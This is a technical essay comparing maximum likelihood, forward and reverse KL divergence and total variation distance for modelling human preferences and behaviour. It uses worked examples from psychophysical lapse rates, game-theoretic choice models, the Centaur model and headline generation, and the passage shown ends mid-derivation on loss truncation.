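# Maximum likelihood and forward KL divergence in models of human preferences and behaviour

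## Maximum likelihood, log loss and the two directions of KL divergence

Maximum likelihood fits a statistical model to data by choosing the parameter values under which the recorded data are most probable. Most models of human preferences and behaviour are fitted this way. Economists use it to model how shoppers choose between products. Roboticists use it to train a controller to predict what a human driver did, which they call behaviour cloning. Chatbot developers use it at least twice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages that follow a language model's first training on raw text, in order: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, often with a reward model that gives each answer a number meant to reflect how much people like it, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised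 fine-tuning maximises the probability of the example answers, and the standard reward model is trained by maximising the probability of the choices that human raters made between pairs of answers.

The likelihood is a product with one factor for each record, so a single factor near zero pulls the whole product towards zero. That factor may come from a slip of the finger, a rater's mistake, a minority's considered view, or an expert's answer that the model gave almost no chance, and the formula does not distinguish between them. A few short pieces of mathematics, given in full below, show how much harm this does and what would be lost by using another formula.

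### Three names for one procedure

Write $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the records and $q_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to outcome $x$. If the records are independent, their joint probability is the product of the $q_\theta(x_i)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum where it was. A minus sign and a division by $N$ then give a quantity to minimise:

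$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(x_i) \;=\; -\sum_x \hat p(x)\log q_\theta(x).$$

This is the average log loss, also known as cross-entropy. On the right, $\hat p(x)$ is the share of the records that equal $x$, the "empirical distribution". Now subtract the entropy of the records, $-\sum_x \hat p(x)\log \hat p(x)$, which does not contain $\theta$:

$$\sum_x \hat p(x)\log\frac{\hat p(x)}{q_\theta(x)} \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q_\theta).$$

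That is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. Two quantities that differ by a constant are minimised at the same point, so the three procedures pick the same parameters. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, goes through the proof for text, and Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, give the general version in two lines. As the number of records grows, $\hat p$ approaches the population distribution $p$, and the quantity to minimise approaches $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$ plus a constant.

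KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL swaps the roles:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q_\theta(x)\log\frac{q_\theta(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Forward KL averages the log ratio over what people did, while reverse KL averages it over what the model does. Estimating reverse KL therefore requires samples from the model and a way to tell how probable each sample is among people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the need to sample from the model as a practical drawback.

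Total variation distance, which has no logarithm, is half the summed absolute difference, $\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q_\theta(x)|$, and lies between 0 and 1. Like forward KL, it can be written as an average over the data, in this case of $1-q_\theta(x)/p(x)$ with negative values replaced by zero. An outcome to which the model gives almost no probability can add an arbitrarily large amount to forward KL, but at most its own frequency to total variation distance.

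*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) also explains what total variation means for imitation. Suppose a rule scores each complete course of behaviour between 0 and 1. Across all such rules, the largest amount by which the imitator's average score can fall below the original's equals the total variation distance between them.

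### An action that people take 2% of the time

Suppose people choose between two actions, taking A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. Model 1 gives B a probability of one in a million, and Model 2 gives it 20%. The figures below use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.000001 | 0.20 |
| Log loss on a record of A | 0.000001 | 0.223 |
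| Log loss on a record of B | 13.8 | 1.61 |
| Forward KL | 0.178 | 0.153 |
| Reverse KL | 0.020 | 0.298 |
| Total variation distance | 0.02 | 0.18 |

In a typical hundred records, model 1 has a total log loss of about 27.6 nats, almost all of it from the two Bs. Model 2 has a small loss on every A, and its total is about 25.1 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore selects model 2, which overstates the probability of B tenfold, over model 1, whose probabilities are right to within two percentage points. Reverse KL and total variation distance both select model 1 by a wide margin.

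The forward-KL ranking is close, though. If model 1's probability for B is raised from one in a million to four in a million, its forward KL falls to 0.151 and it ranks first. At one in a thousand, which is still twenty times too low, its forward KL falls to 0.041. Log loss therefore penalises a model fairly lightly for underestimating a rare act, but heavily for treating it as practically impossible. The ranking can also depend on a single record. In a sample of a hundred with one B, model 1 has the lower total loss, 13.8 against 23.7, but a second B reverses the order.

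The right ranking depends on what the model is for. Model 1 is a poor choice for setting odds or holding reserves against B, because under its probabilities, odds of nearly a million to one against B are fair. Model 2 is probably a poor choice for acting in people's place, because it picks B one time in five. By the result of Rohatgi and colleagues, its worst shortfall in reward is 0.18, against 0.02 for model 1. Behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning use a score designed for forecasts to choose a model that will act.

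The dilemma exists only because neither candidate is right. If the model could give B any probability from 0 to 1, 2% would be the best choice under all three measures.

### What one improbable record does to training

Discussions of this subject often run together three statements about a record to which the model gave a tiny probability $q$.

First, the loss on that record has no upper limit, because $-\log q$ goes to infinity as $q$ goes to zero. It grows slowly, though, with each thousandfold drop in $q$ adding about 6.9 nats.

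Second, the slope of the loss with respect to $q$ is $-1/q$, which is minus a million when $q$ is one in a million. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) base part of their case against maximum likelihood on this slope in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*. They write the gradient as $1/q$ times the gradient of the model's probability, and conclude that a bad sample with $q$ near zero makes the gradient very large and moves the parameters a long way towards the noise.

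Third comes the slope that training actually follows, and here the conclusion fails. A language model does not adjust $q$ directly, and nor do most models of choice. The model produces a score $z$, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $q_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The slope of an option's probability with respect to its own logit is $q(1-q)$. Multiply that by $-1/q$ and the dangerous factor cancels, which leaves $-(1-q)$, a number that never exceeds 1 in size. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, prove a general form of this: for any loss $f(q)$ on the observed option, the pull on its logit has size $-f'(q)\,q(1-q)$. So the gradient that Ji and colleagues multiply by $1/q$ is itself shrinking in proportion to $q$. (The layers of a network can magnify the pull on its way back to the parameters, and a long answer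 contributes one such term for each token, or word piece. Neither effect grows like $1/q$.)

The weaker claim that log loss gives more weight to surprising records still holds. A record with a model probability of one in a million pulls with a strength of almost exactly 1, while a record at 0.9 pulls with a strength of 0.1, so the surprising record counts ten times as much as the familiar one. Li and colleagues study the alternative loss $1-q$, which others have reached by rewriting the fine-tuning gradient as reinforcement learning. Under that loss, the familiar record pulls with a strength of 0.09 and the surprising one with a strength of about one in a million, so training practically ignores the surprising record.

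The average over all the data can mislead in the other direction. For a softmax model, the average push on B's logit under forward KL equals B's frequency in the data minus the probability the model gives it. The push is 0.02 upwards for model 1 and 0.18 downwards for model 2, so model 1 gets the smaller push even though its forward KL is larger.

The limit of 1 on a record's pull comes from the softmax, not from maximum likelihood in general. When a model predicts a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, with a normal distribution, its log loss is the squared distance between the record and the mean, divided by twice the variance, plus a term that does not depend on the mean. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives this formula. The pull on the mean is the distance divided by the variance, so it keeps growing however far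 away the record is. A record ten standard deviations away pulls ten times as hard as a record one standard deviation away. The popular picture of an outlier dragging the whole model towards itself is accurate in this case.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

To show how the direction of KL affects a model that is too simple for its data, Zhang and colleagues fit a single normal curve to a mixture of normal curves with separate humps. The curve that minimises forward KL has the mean and variance of the whole mixture, so it can be centred between the humps and put a lot of probability where there are hardly any data. The curve that minimises reverse KL covers one hump and leaves out the rest. These results are usually called mass-covering and mode-seeking, respectively. In a similar experiment by Ji and colleagues, the curve that minimised total variation distance fitted the larger hump.

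The reason is that the two directions average over different distributions. Forward KL averages over the data, so it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, and it has no term for outcomes absent from the data. Probability outside the data is still penalised indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and whatever the model gives to unseen outcomes leaves less for the records. Model 2's loss of 0.223 nats on every A is exactly this penalty. Aboulalaâ's reading that probability outside the data goes unpenalised is therefore right only term by term.

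The indirect penalty can be too small to keep implausible tokens out of generated text. By Aboulalaâ's rough calculation, if a language model puts 3% of its probability at each step on implausible tokens, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the error. (The chance of avoiding them all is about two in ten million.) Chatbots commonly use a rule that cuts off this tail of implausible tokens before each token is drawn, and Aboulalaâ interprets such rules as correcting a poor fit in the tail.

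### The case for maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood has remained in use despite these problems for good reasons, the oldest of which concern its behaviour in large samples. If the family of models contains the true distribution, then under mild conditions maximum likelihood is consistent (it converges on the truth as data accumulate) and efficient (asymptotically, no other regular estimator has a smaller variance). Li and Malik (2018) start their defence of the method from these properties in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

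Rohatgi and colleagues quote a finite-sample guarantee in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2$, which is closely related to total variation. If the truth is one of $M$ candidate models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model that maximum likelihood selects from $n$ records is within $2\log(M/\delta)/n$ of the truth. With a thousand candidates, a thousand records and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.02, which implies that the selected model's average on any score between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.14 below the true distribution's. The bound does not depend on the length of the behaviour, so it is the same for a conversation of ten thousand tokens as for one of ten.

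Another argument for log loss is that it is strictly proper: a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. This is because KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Many plausible losses lack this property. In the example, the expected value of $1-q$ is lowest for a model that gives A a probability of 1, so training on it would push B's probability to 0, even if one person in fifty really wants B. Aboulalaâ adds that log loss is, up to scale and a constant, the only strictly proper score that depends only on the probability of the event that occurred.

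Propriety only guarantees that the best expected score goes to a model that matches the probabilities of the process that produced the records. This limit matters a great deal with human data. If 2% of the records are slips, the best-scoring model also slips 2% of the time. The objective takes no account of what is correct, as Aboulalaâ stresses, or of what people would endorse on reflection.

Convenience probably explains more of the method's popularity than the theorems do. Log loss can be computed from just the records and the model's probabilities for them, while total variation distance requires the true probability $p(x)$, which nobody has. Ji and colleagues consider the obvious substitute of treating each record as if it had a true probability of 1. But the total variation distance between that distribution and the model is exactly $1-q(x)$, which is the improper loss that erases minorities.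 They settle on a loss with an adjustable weight that moves it between this extreme and ordinary log loss.

Reverse KL has a worse problem. Li and Malik point out that a finite data set gives zero probability to everything outside it. Reverse KL to such a data set is therefore infinite for any model that ever produces something new, so the objective, taken literally, prohibits generalisation. Zhang and colleagues make the divergence finite by adding the same random noise to the data and to the model's outputs. They got sharper images with reverse KL this way, but still began their image training with forward KL to keep the model from collapsing onto a few kinds of image.

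Li and Malik also argue that better samples are more likely to mean a better model when the model is trained by maximum likelihood, which does not let it leave out part of the data. Under an objective that does, a model can produce better-looking samples by leaving out the hard parts.

The log probability of a sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so the forward KL between whole sequences equals the sum of the forward KLs at each step, averaged over the situations in the data. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) shows that matching a language model's whole answers under forward KL gives the ordinary token-by-token loss of supervised fine-tuning. For total variation distance, Ji and colleagues could prove only that the sum over steps is an upper bound on the distance between sequences.

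### When the choice of divergence matters

All three measures are zero only when the model equals the true distribution. If the model family contains that distribution, data are plentiful and the optimiser reaches the minimum, all three therefore give the same answer. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) makes this point about policies, the rules by which an agent picks its actions. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in practice when a neural network they trained with reverse KL on seven clusters of points covered all seven. "Mode-seeking" describes what reverse KL tends to do to a model that cannot fit the whole distribution, so it is a poor guide to how more flexible models behave. However, *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) warns that even highly expressive models may perform differently under forward and reverse KL.

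The first departure from this case is misspecification, where no member of the family matches the truth. Maximum likelihood then converges on the member that is closest in forward KL, which may be far from the truth by another measure. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an extreme version of the 2% example, with only two candidate models. The better one is wrong only in a situation that occurs with frequency $\varepsilon$, where it assigns extremely small probabilities to what happens. The other is far from the truth. However small $\varepsilon$ is, once there are enough records, minimising log loss selects the worse model with a probability of at least 63%, and collecting more data does not fix this.

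The construction needs those extremely small probabilities. If no model in the family understates the probability of any step by more than a factor $W$, the damage is bounded and grows roughly as the length of the sequence times $\log W$. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, not only log loss, the damage on some problems is proportional to length. They note as a caveat that the misfit in those problems is exponentially small to begin with. A different estimator, which replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, avoids the dependence on length, but it requires a search over pairs of models and is impractical for large models.

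Total variation distance, the robust choice, is practical for simpler models. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Outcomes with the Total Variation Distance* (Knoblauch and Vomfell, 2020) used it to fit models of counts and categories to contaminated data, which improved predictions on both simulated and real data sets. For text, a cruder way to gain robustness is loss truncation, which drops the records with the highest loss. Models of data about people are likely to be misspecified, because they often assume a single rule for everybody, while the data mix careful and careless participants, and people who disagree.

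The choice also matters in small samples, though not always in the direction one would expect. If people take B 2% of the time, a sample of 100 observations has about a 13% chance of containing no B. Maximum likelihood then pushes the estimated probability of B towards zero. If the model is fitted until that probability is almost zero, its loss will be enormous the first time someone takes B.

The remaining case is training that stops early, as fine-tuning usually does to avoid overfitting. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) works out a single training step for a model with a free logit for every option. Both directions of KL eventually lead to the same distribution, but their updates differ along the way. Under forward KL, the update to an option's logit is proportional to the gap between the option's target probability and its current one.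 Under reverse KL, the update has the current probability as a factor. Reverse KL can therefore shift probability quickly among options the model already rates as likely, but it hardly changes the probability of the others. Starting from model 1, with a step size of 1, training on forward KL takes about 250 steps to bring B to half its true frequency, while training on reverse KL takes more than 50,000.

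## Slips by participants in choice experiments

In a common type of perception experiment, a participant sees two displays and presses a key to indicate which one contains a faint pattern. The researcher repeats this with patterns of several intensities. When the pattern is strong, the answer is obvious, and most remaining errors come from a blink, a moment of inattention or a finger on the wrong key. These errors carry almost no information about eyesight, but under maximum likelihood a single one can change the result.

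### The psychometric function and the lapse rate

Researchers summarise such an experiment with a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each stimulus intensity $x$. Wichmann and Hill (2001) write it as

$$\psi(x)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x;\alpha,\beta).$$

$F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and represents the perceptual mechanism, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting its position and steepness. The parameter $\gamma$ is the chance of guessing correctly, 0.5 with two alternatives. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the share of errors that remains however strong the stimulus is. Researchers mostly want two numbers from the fit: the threshold, which is the intensity at which $F$ reaches one half, and the slope of $F$ at that point. (Some authors use "lapse rate" for the share of trials on which attention fails. Half of the resulting guesses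 are right, so a rate of 5% in that sense leaves a ceiling of 97.5% correct, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out.)

Experimenters commonly fixed the lapse rate $\lambda$ at 0, which assumes that observers never get an easy trial wrong. Wichmann and Hill illustrate the problem with a hypothetical observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials. Before the last trial, the best-fitting curve has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial, at the highest intensity, the observer blinks and guesses wrongly. Refitting with $\lambda$ at 0 gives a slope of 0.560, so a single trial out of 300 has nearly halved the estimate. If $\lambda$ is free to vary, the slope is 1.062 and the estimated lapse rate is 0.014.

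The change is large because the first curve's parameters imply a probability of about 3 in $10^{15}$ for an error at the highest intensity, a loss of 33 nats. Since the curve has to approach 1, it can only make the error more probable by becoming shallower everywhere. There is also no softmax to limit the error's effect on the parameters. For the Weibull function used here, the loss on an error grows as $(x/\alpha)^\beta$, where $x$ is the intensity and $\beta$ is above 4 in this example.

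If a model gives a slip a probability of one in a million, that slip adds 13.8 nats to the negative log-likelihood. A lapse term that raises the probability to 1% reduces this to 4.6 nats. The lapse term also lowers the probability of the right answer by 1%, which adds about 0.01 nats for every correct trial. It therefore lowers the total as long as participants slip more often than about once in 900 easy trials.

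To test how much this matters in typical laboratory experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated an observer with a known threshold and slope. They varied the lapse rate from 0 to 5%, the number of trials from 120 to 960, and the placement of the six test intensities. In each condition they fitted 2,000 simulated data sets with $\lambda$ fixed at 0 and another 2,000 with $\lambda$ free to vary between 0 and 0.06. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0 lowered the median slope estimate by up to 30% and shifted the median threshold estimate by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. The placements with the largest biases included intensities easy enough for $F$ to exceed 0.9.

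With more trials, the bias stayed about the same size while the spread of the estimates shrank, so at 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval. The bias comes from misspecification, since no curve without lapses matches an observer who has them.

Estimating the lapse rate $\lambda$ as a free parameter practically removed the bias with 480 or more trials. With 120 trials, however, it overestimated the slope, and for lapse rates up to 2% this error was at least as large as the error from fixing $\lambda$ at 0. It also made the estimates less precise for some placements. Fixing $\lambda$ at a small positive value worked only if the true lapse rate was within about 0.01 of that value.

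Leaving out easy trials would be a poor solution. Wichmann and Hill point out that results at high performance levels influence the fit so strongly because they carry a lot of information about the curve. Maximum likelihood's sensitivity to these results makes it efficient when participants make no slips, even though it also lets a slip such as a blink distort the fit.

### Noise terms in models of strategic choice

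Game theory has an extreme version of the same problem. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and many actions have a probability of exactly zero. If one participant takes one of those actions, the likelihood of the whole data set is zero, which is no better than the score of a theory that is wrong about everybody.

The standard fix is to add a noise term. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared several families of models that differ in where the noise comes from. In their level-k model, a level-0 player chooses uniformly at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1. As with a lapse rate, players above level 0 make an error with some fixed probability, which the model spreads evenly over the remaining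 actions.

In quantal response models, costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{c\,u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff and $c$ is a precision parameter that the researcher estimates. (Work on inferring rewards from behaviour calls people who choose this way Boltzmann-rational.) Some actions are still almost impossible under these models. At a precision of 2 per dollar, a mistake that costs \$7 has a probability of less than one in a million and a log loss of 14 nats.

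A slip of the finger is equally likely whatever the stakes, so it can distort the estimated precision just as a blink distorts the estimated slope of a psychometric function. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two options that differ by \$7 and presses the wrong key once. The precision that maximises the likelihood of these choices is 0.66 per dollar. The model then predicts that this person would pick the better of two options that differ by \$1 only 66% of the time, even if they err only by slipping once in every hundred choices. A model with a fixed error rate fits this participant well, but it doesn't capture people's tendency to make more errors when errors cost less.

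Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated each model by maximum likelihood on part of the data from ten published collections of experiments and scored it by likelihood on the rest. The best of the established models, quantal level-k, combined limited steps of reasoning with errors that are less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. A well-chosen noise term therefore improves predictions of new choices as well as preventing infinities.

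### What the noise term absorbs

The cognitive hierarchy model has no error term, but its level-0 players choose at random, which keeps every action's probability above zero. Colin Camerer and colleagues, who proposed the model, assumed that the number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution and recommended an average of 1.5, which means that 22% of players choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 99% interval for the average was 0.51 to 0.59, which implies that 55% to 60% do.

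It seems unlikely that more than half of the participants chose without thinking. In the model, only random players take actions that the reasoning players would not, so maximizing the likelihood probably raised the estimated share of random players to cover choices that people made for reasons the model leaves out. Wright and Leyton-Brown also found that the best-fitting parameters of quantal level-k did not match their intended economic meanings. They recommended a simpler model with more plausible parameter values and better predictions.

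Lapse rates in perception research are open to the same doubt. Wichmann and Hill capped theirs at 6%, reasoning that a higher rate normally means something went wrong with the experiment. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* allowed rates of up to about 60% and interpreted them as measuring how difficult each listener found the task. The title of *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives another interpretation, that participants who seem to slip are deliberately trying the other option. A lapse parameter can therefore improve a model's fit without showing whether participants were inattentive, unable to do the task or curious.

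Choice data alone rarely show whether an unexpected choice was random exploration or a slip. One alternative, described in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, is to mix in "catch trials", easy trials that serve only to measure lapses. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) separates exploration from slips within the model. A participant's decision, including any random exploration, follows from beliefs and values, and the recorded action may deviate from that decision through a slip, with a probability that the researcher estimates. This separation makes the assumption explicit, but a researcher still needs data in which exploration and slips would look different.

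### Selten's objection and the axioms for scoring

Adding a noise term changes the theory a researcher is testing, and some researchers have preferred to change the score instead. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected that the logarithmic score is so sensitive to small probabilities that one rare observation can decide a comparison between theories. He showed that four properties single out the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome.

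One of the properties is neutrality. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) explains that a neutral rule gives the same expected penalty for predicting $r$ when $p$ is true as for predicting $p$ when $r$ is true. Log loss is not neutral because KL divergence is not symmetric. In the earlier example of an action that people take 2% of the time, model 1's penalty was 0.178 nats in one direction and 0.020 in the other. Under the quadratic rule, it is 0.0008 in both directions.

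d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, start from a different requirement. Behavioural models with few parameters can rarely match the truth exactly, so a score has to rank wrong predictions sensibly. They call one prediction a Pareto improvement on another if, for every action, its probability is at least as close to the target from the same side, and for some action strictly closer. Their five axioms are as follows, with the verdict on log loss (averaged over records), forward KL and squared L2 error, which is the sum of squared differences between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

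| Axiom | Requirement | Log loss | Forward KL | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Pareto-alignment | A Pareto improvement towards the true distribution lowers the expected loss | No | No | Yes |
| Sample Pareto-alignment | A Pareto improvement towards the observed frequencies lowers the loss | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical distribution sufficiency | Only the observed frequencies matter, not the number or order of records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
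| Counterfactual Pareto-regularity | If new data of the same size lie closer to a fixed prediction, the loss falls | No | No | Yes |
| Zero minimum | A prediction equal to the observed frequencies has zero loss | No | Yes | Yes |

Log loss fails the last two axioms because it includes the unpredictability of the data. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of players will defect and 40% will cooperate. If six out of ten defect, the prediction is perfect, but the log loss is 0.67 nats. If nine out of ten defect, the prediction is worse, but the log loss falls to 0.55. Forward KL excludes that unpredictability, so it is 0 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

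The failure of Pareto-alignment concerns rare actions. In an example by d'Eon and colleagues, 100 participants choose among three actions, and 1 takes the first, 19 take the second and 80 take the third. One theory predicts the probabilities (0, 1, 0) and another predicts (0, 0.2, 0.8). The second theory is almost exactly right, but both have infinite loss because they give zero probability to the first action, which one participant took. The squared L2 error is 1.30 for the first theory and 0.0002 for the second.

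The failure depends on the zero, however. Suppose that prediction $q$ is a Pareto improvement on prediction $f$ towards the frequencies $p$, and that both give every action some probability. Log loss is a convex function of the prediction, and its slope at $q$ in the direction of $f$ is

$$\sum_a \frac{p_a}{q_a}\,(q_a-f_a)\;\ge\;\sum_a (q_a-f_a)=0.$$

The inequality holds for each action separately, because $p_a/q_a$ is at least 1 wherever $q$ raises the probability and at most 1 wherever $q$ lowers it. Moving from $q$ back towards $f$ therefore never lowers the loss. A similar argument works for counterfactual Pareto-regularity, so forward KL satisfies all five axioms for any model with a noise term that gives every action positive probability. The axioms are a good reason not to score a bare Nash equilibrium by log loss, but a much weaker reason not to use log loss for models like those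 of Wright and Leyton-Brown.

Defenders of log loss appeal to the likelihood principle, under which the likelihood contains all the evidence about which candidate distribution produced the data, provided that one of them did. According to Bickel, the logarithmic score is the only scoring rule consistent with this principle and with using the data to update the weights of competing forecasters. d'Eon and colleagues answer that the argument assumes one of the candidates is correct, and a simple behavioural model usually is not. Their answer is fair, but it shows only that the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to contain all the relevant evidence, not that researchers should measure closeness by squared error.

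With more than two outcomes, squared error can give a better score to a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. If A happens, a forecast of 48% for A and 26% each for B and C beats a forecast of 50% for A, 50% for B and nothing for C. Squared error also barely penalises mistakes about rare behaviour. Giving zero probability to something that 2% of people do adds as little to the expected penalty as predicting 52% for something that half of them do. That is convenient if the 2% are slips, but a researcher who cares about a minority's considered choices would learn very little from the score.

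The two scores often agree in practice. Bickel studied five years of a Stanford exam on which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four possible answers. The rank correlation between total scores under the two rules was 0.991, but the students knew the logarithmic rule would determine their marks, so they had good reason to avoid probabilities near zero. In an older experiment on forecasting stock prices with the quadratic rule, the correlation in single sessions ranged from 0.77 to 0.94.

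The dispute matters less for training, where d'Eon and colleagues accept proper scoring rules. They object only to using them to report performance. The Brier score differs from squared L2 error by an amount that depends only on the data, so the same model minimizes both, and the Brier score is easier to compute record by record. d'Eon and colleagues also exempt deep neural networks from the Pareto-alignment axioms, because these models are flexible enough that propriety is sufficient.

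### Centaur

Log loss remains the standard for large neural models of human choice. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in August 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model to predict what participants do in psychology experiments. They built a dataset, Psych-101, by rewriting 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for one pass through the data, counting the log loss only on the tokens that record a participant's response.

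Centaur needs no separate lapse term. Its softmax gives every response some probability, and its training data is large enough for it to learn how often people slip in each situation, so the participants it simulates will slip too.

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for evaluation. According to the preprint, Centaur's average log loss per response was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. On a three-option task of a kind absent from the training data, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model scored 0.98. Random guessing would score 1.10.

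None of these comparisons reports rare and common responses separately, and their separate contributions can't be recovered from the averages. If Llama gave 1% of the responses a probability of one in a million, those responses alone would add 0.14 nats to its average, which equals Centaur's entire advantage over it. A gain of that size could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from avoiding a few extreme misses. An average log loss also doesn't show the lowest loss achievable, so 0.44 does not indicate how much further any model could reduce it.

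In a more relevant test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur play through experiments using its own earlier responses, and compared the spread of its behaviour with that of people. In a task that distinguishes learning by habit from learning by planning, some simulated participants relied only on habit, some only on planning and some on a mixture, as the human participants did. Centaur therefore does not simply imitate the average person. However, the test compared whole strategies and did not examine the probability of individual unlikely responses.

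Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur models cognition. Science (2025) reported that several cognitive scientists doubted that the model works like a human mind, though some saw value in the data set. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues tested it on short-term memory, where people can usually recall about seven digits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits and could be prompted to respond in a superhuman one millisecond. Log loss on held-out participants detects such failures poorly because it averages over the tasks people were given and the responses they made. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that the model's fundamental limitation is its understanding of instructions.

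*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes one of the supporting results. Binz and colleagues had found that people took longer to respond when Centaur's predictions were more uncertain, and that this uncertainty explained response times better than the other models' uncertainty did. The paper argues that this result merely restates how well Centaur fits choices, since training makes its output distribution approximate the human one. That is a good argument against treating the result as evidence of a human-like mechanism. But Binz and colleagues did not train Centaur on response times, so the result does suggest that its probabilities track how hard people find a choice. It doesn't show how accurate those probabilities are for responses that only one person in a hundred gives. Breaking down the log loss by response frequency could show this.

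## News headlines that contain facts missing from the article

A journalist who writes a headline for a wire story often knows things that the story's opening sentence leaves out, such as the day of the week. The journalist includes such details deliberately, and they are usually correct. But when a language model is trained to write headlines from opening sentences alone, its input lacks these details, and maximum likelihood still trains it to include details of this kind.

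In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news articles used to train summarisation models. They found that 35% of the headlines included a fact missing from the source text. In one example, the text said that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added that businesses could get it on Thursday.

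Under a standard language model, headlines with new facts had a mean log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. If these figures are in nats, the model gave a typical headline with new facts about a millionth of the probability it gave a typical headline without them. The loss is summed over a headline's tokens, so differences in length may explain part of the gap. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% required new facts. By these averages, the 35% of headlines with new facts account for about 47% of the total loss, so predicting them better could reduce a model's loss substantially.

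### How true headlines teach a model to write false ones

Suppose 10% of the headlines for some kind of story end with a weekday that the article does not mention, and the five weekdays are equally common. A model that almost never added a weekday would have a very large loss on those headlines. Log loss is lowest when the model gives each day a probability of 2%. A tenth of the headlines it generates will then end with a weekday, and four out of five of those weekdays will be wrong. So 8% of its headlines will be false, even though the journalists' headlines were all true and the model matches their frequencies exactly.

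Kang and Hashimoto attribute unsupported facts in generated headlines to log loss's sensitivity to outliers, but this explanation applies only to models that are too simple for their data. The model in the weekday example matches the distribution of the journalists' headlines exactly. Its total variation distance from that distribution is therefore zero, and training with a more robust measure of distance would not correct it. Removing the headlines with unsupported weekdays from the training data would correct it, because that changes the distribution the model is trained to match.

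### From Pinsker's inequality to loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto's stated goal was a model whose headlines are hard to distinguish from human ones. Total variation distance measures this directly. If a classifier sees one text, equally likely to come from a person or the model, the lowest error rate it can achieve is half of one minus the total variation distance. Since nobody can compute that distance for real text, they started from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds it by forward KL:

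$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A small forward KL therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but a large forward KL does not guarantee a large one. For the two models of an action that people take 2% of the time, Pinsker's inequality gives upper limits of 0.30 for model 1 and 0.28 for model 2. The true distances are 0.02 and 0.18, so model 1 is closer despite having the higher limit.

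The remedy is to set aside a fraction $c$ of the data. Write the data distribution as $p=(1-c)\,p_t+c\,r$, where $p_t$ is the part to keep and $r$ the part to drop. Then $p_t-p=c\,(p_t-r)$, so the distance between $p_t$ and $p$ is at most $c$. The triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality give

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(p_t,q)+c\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)}+c.$$

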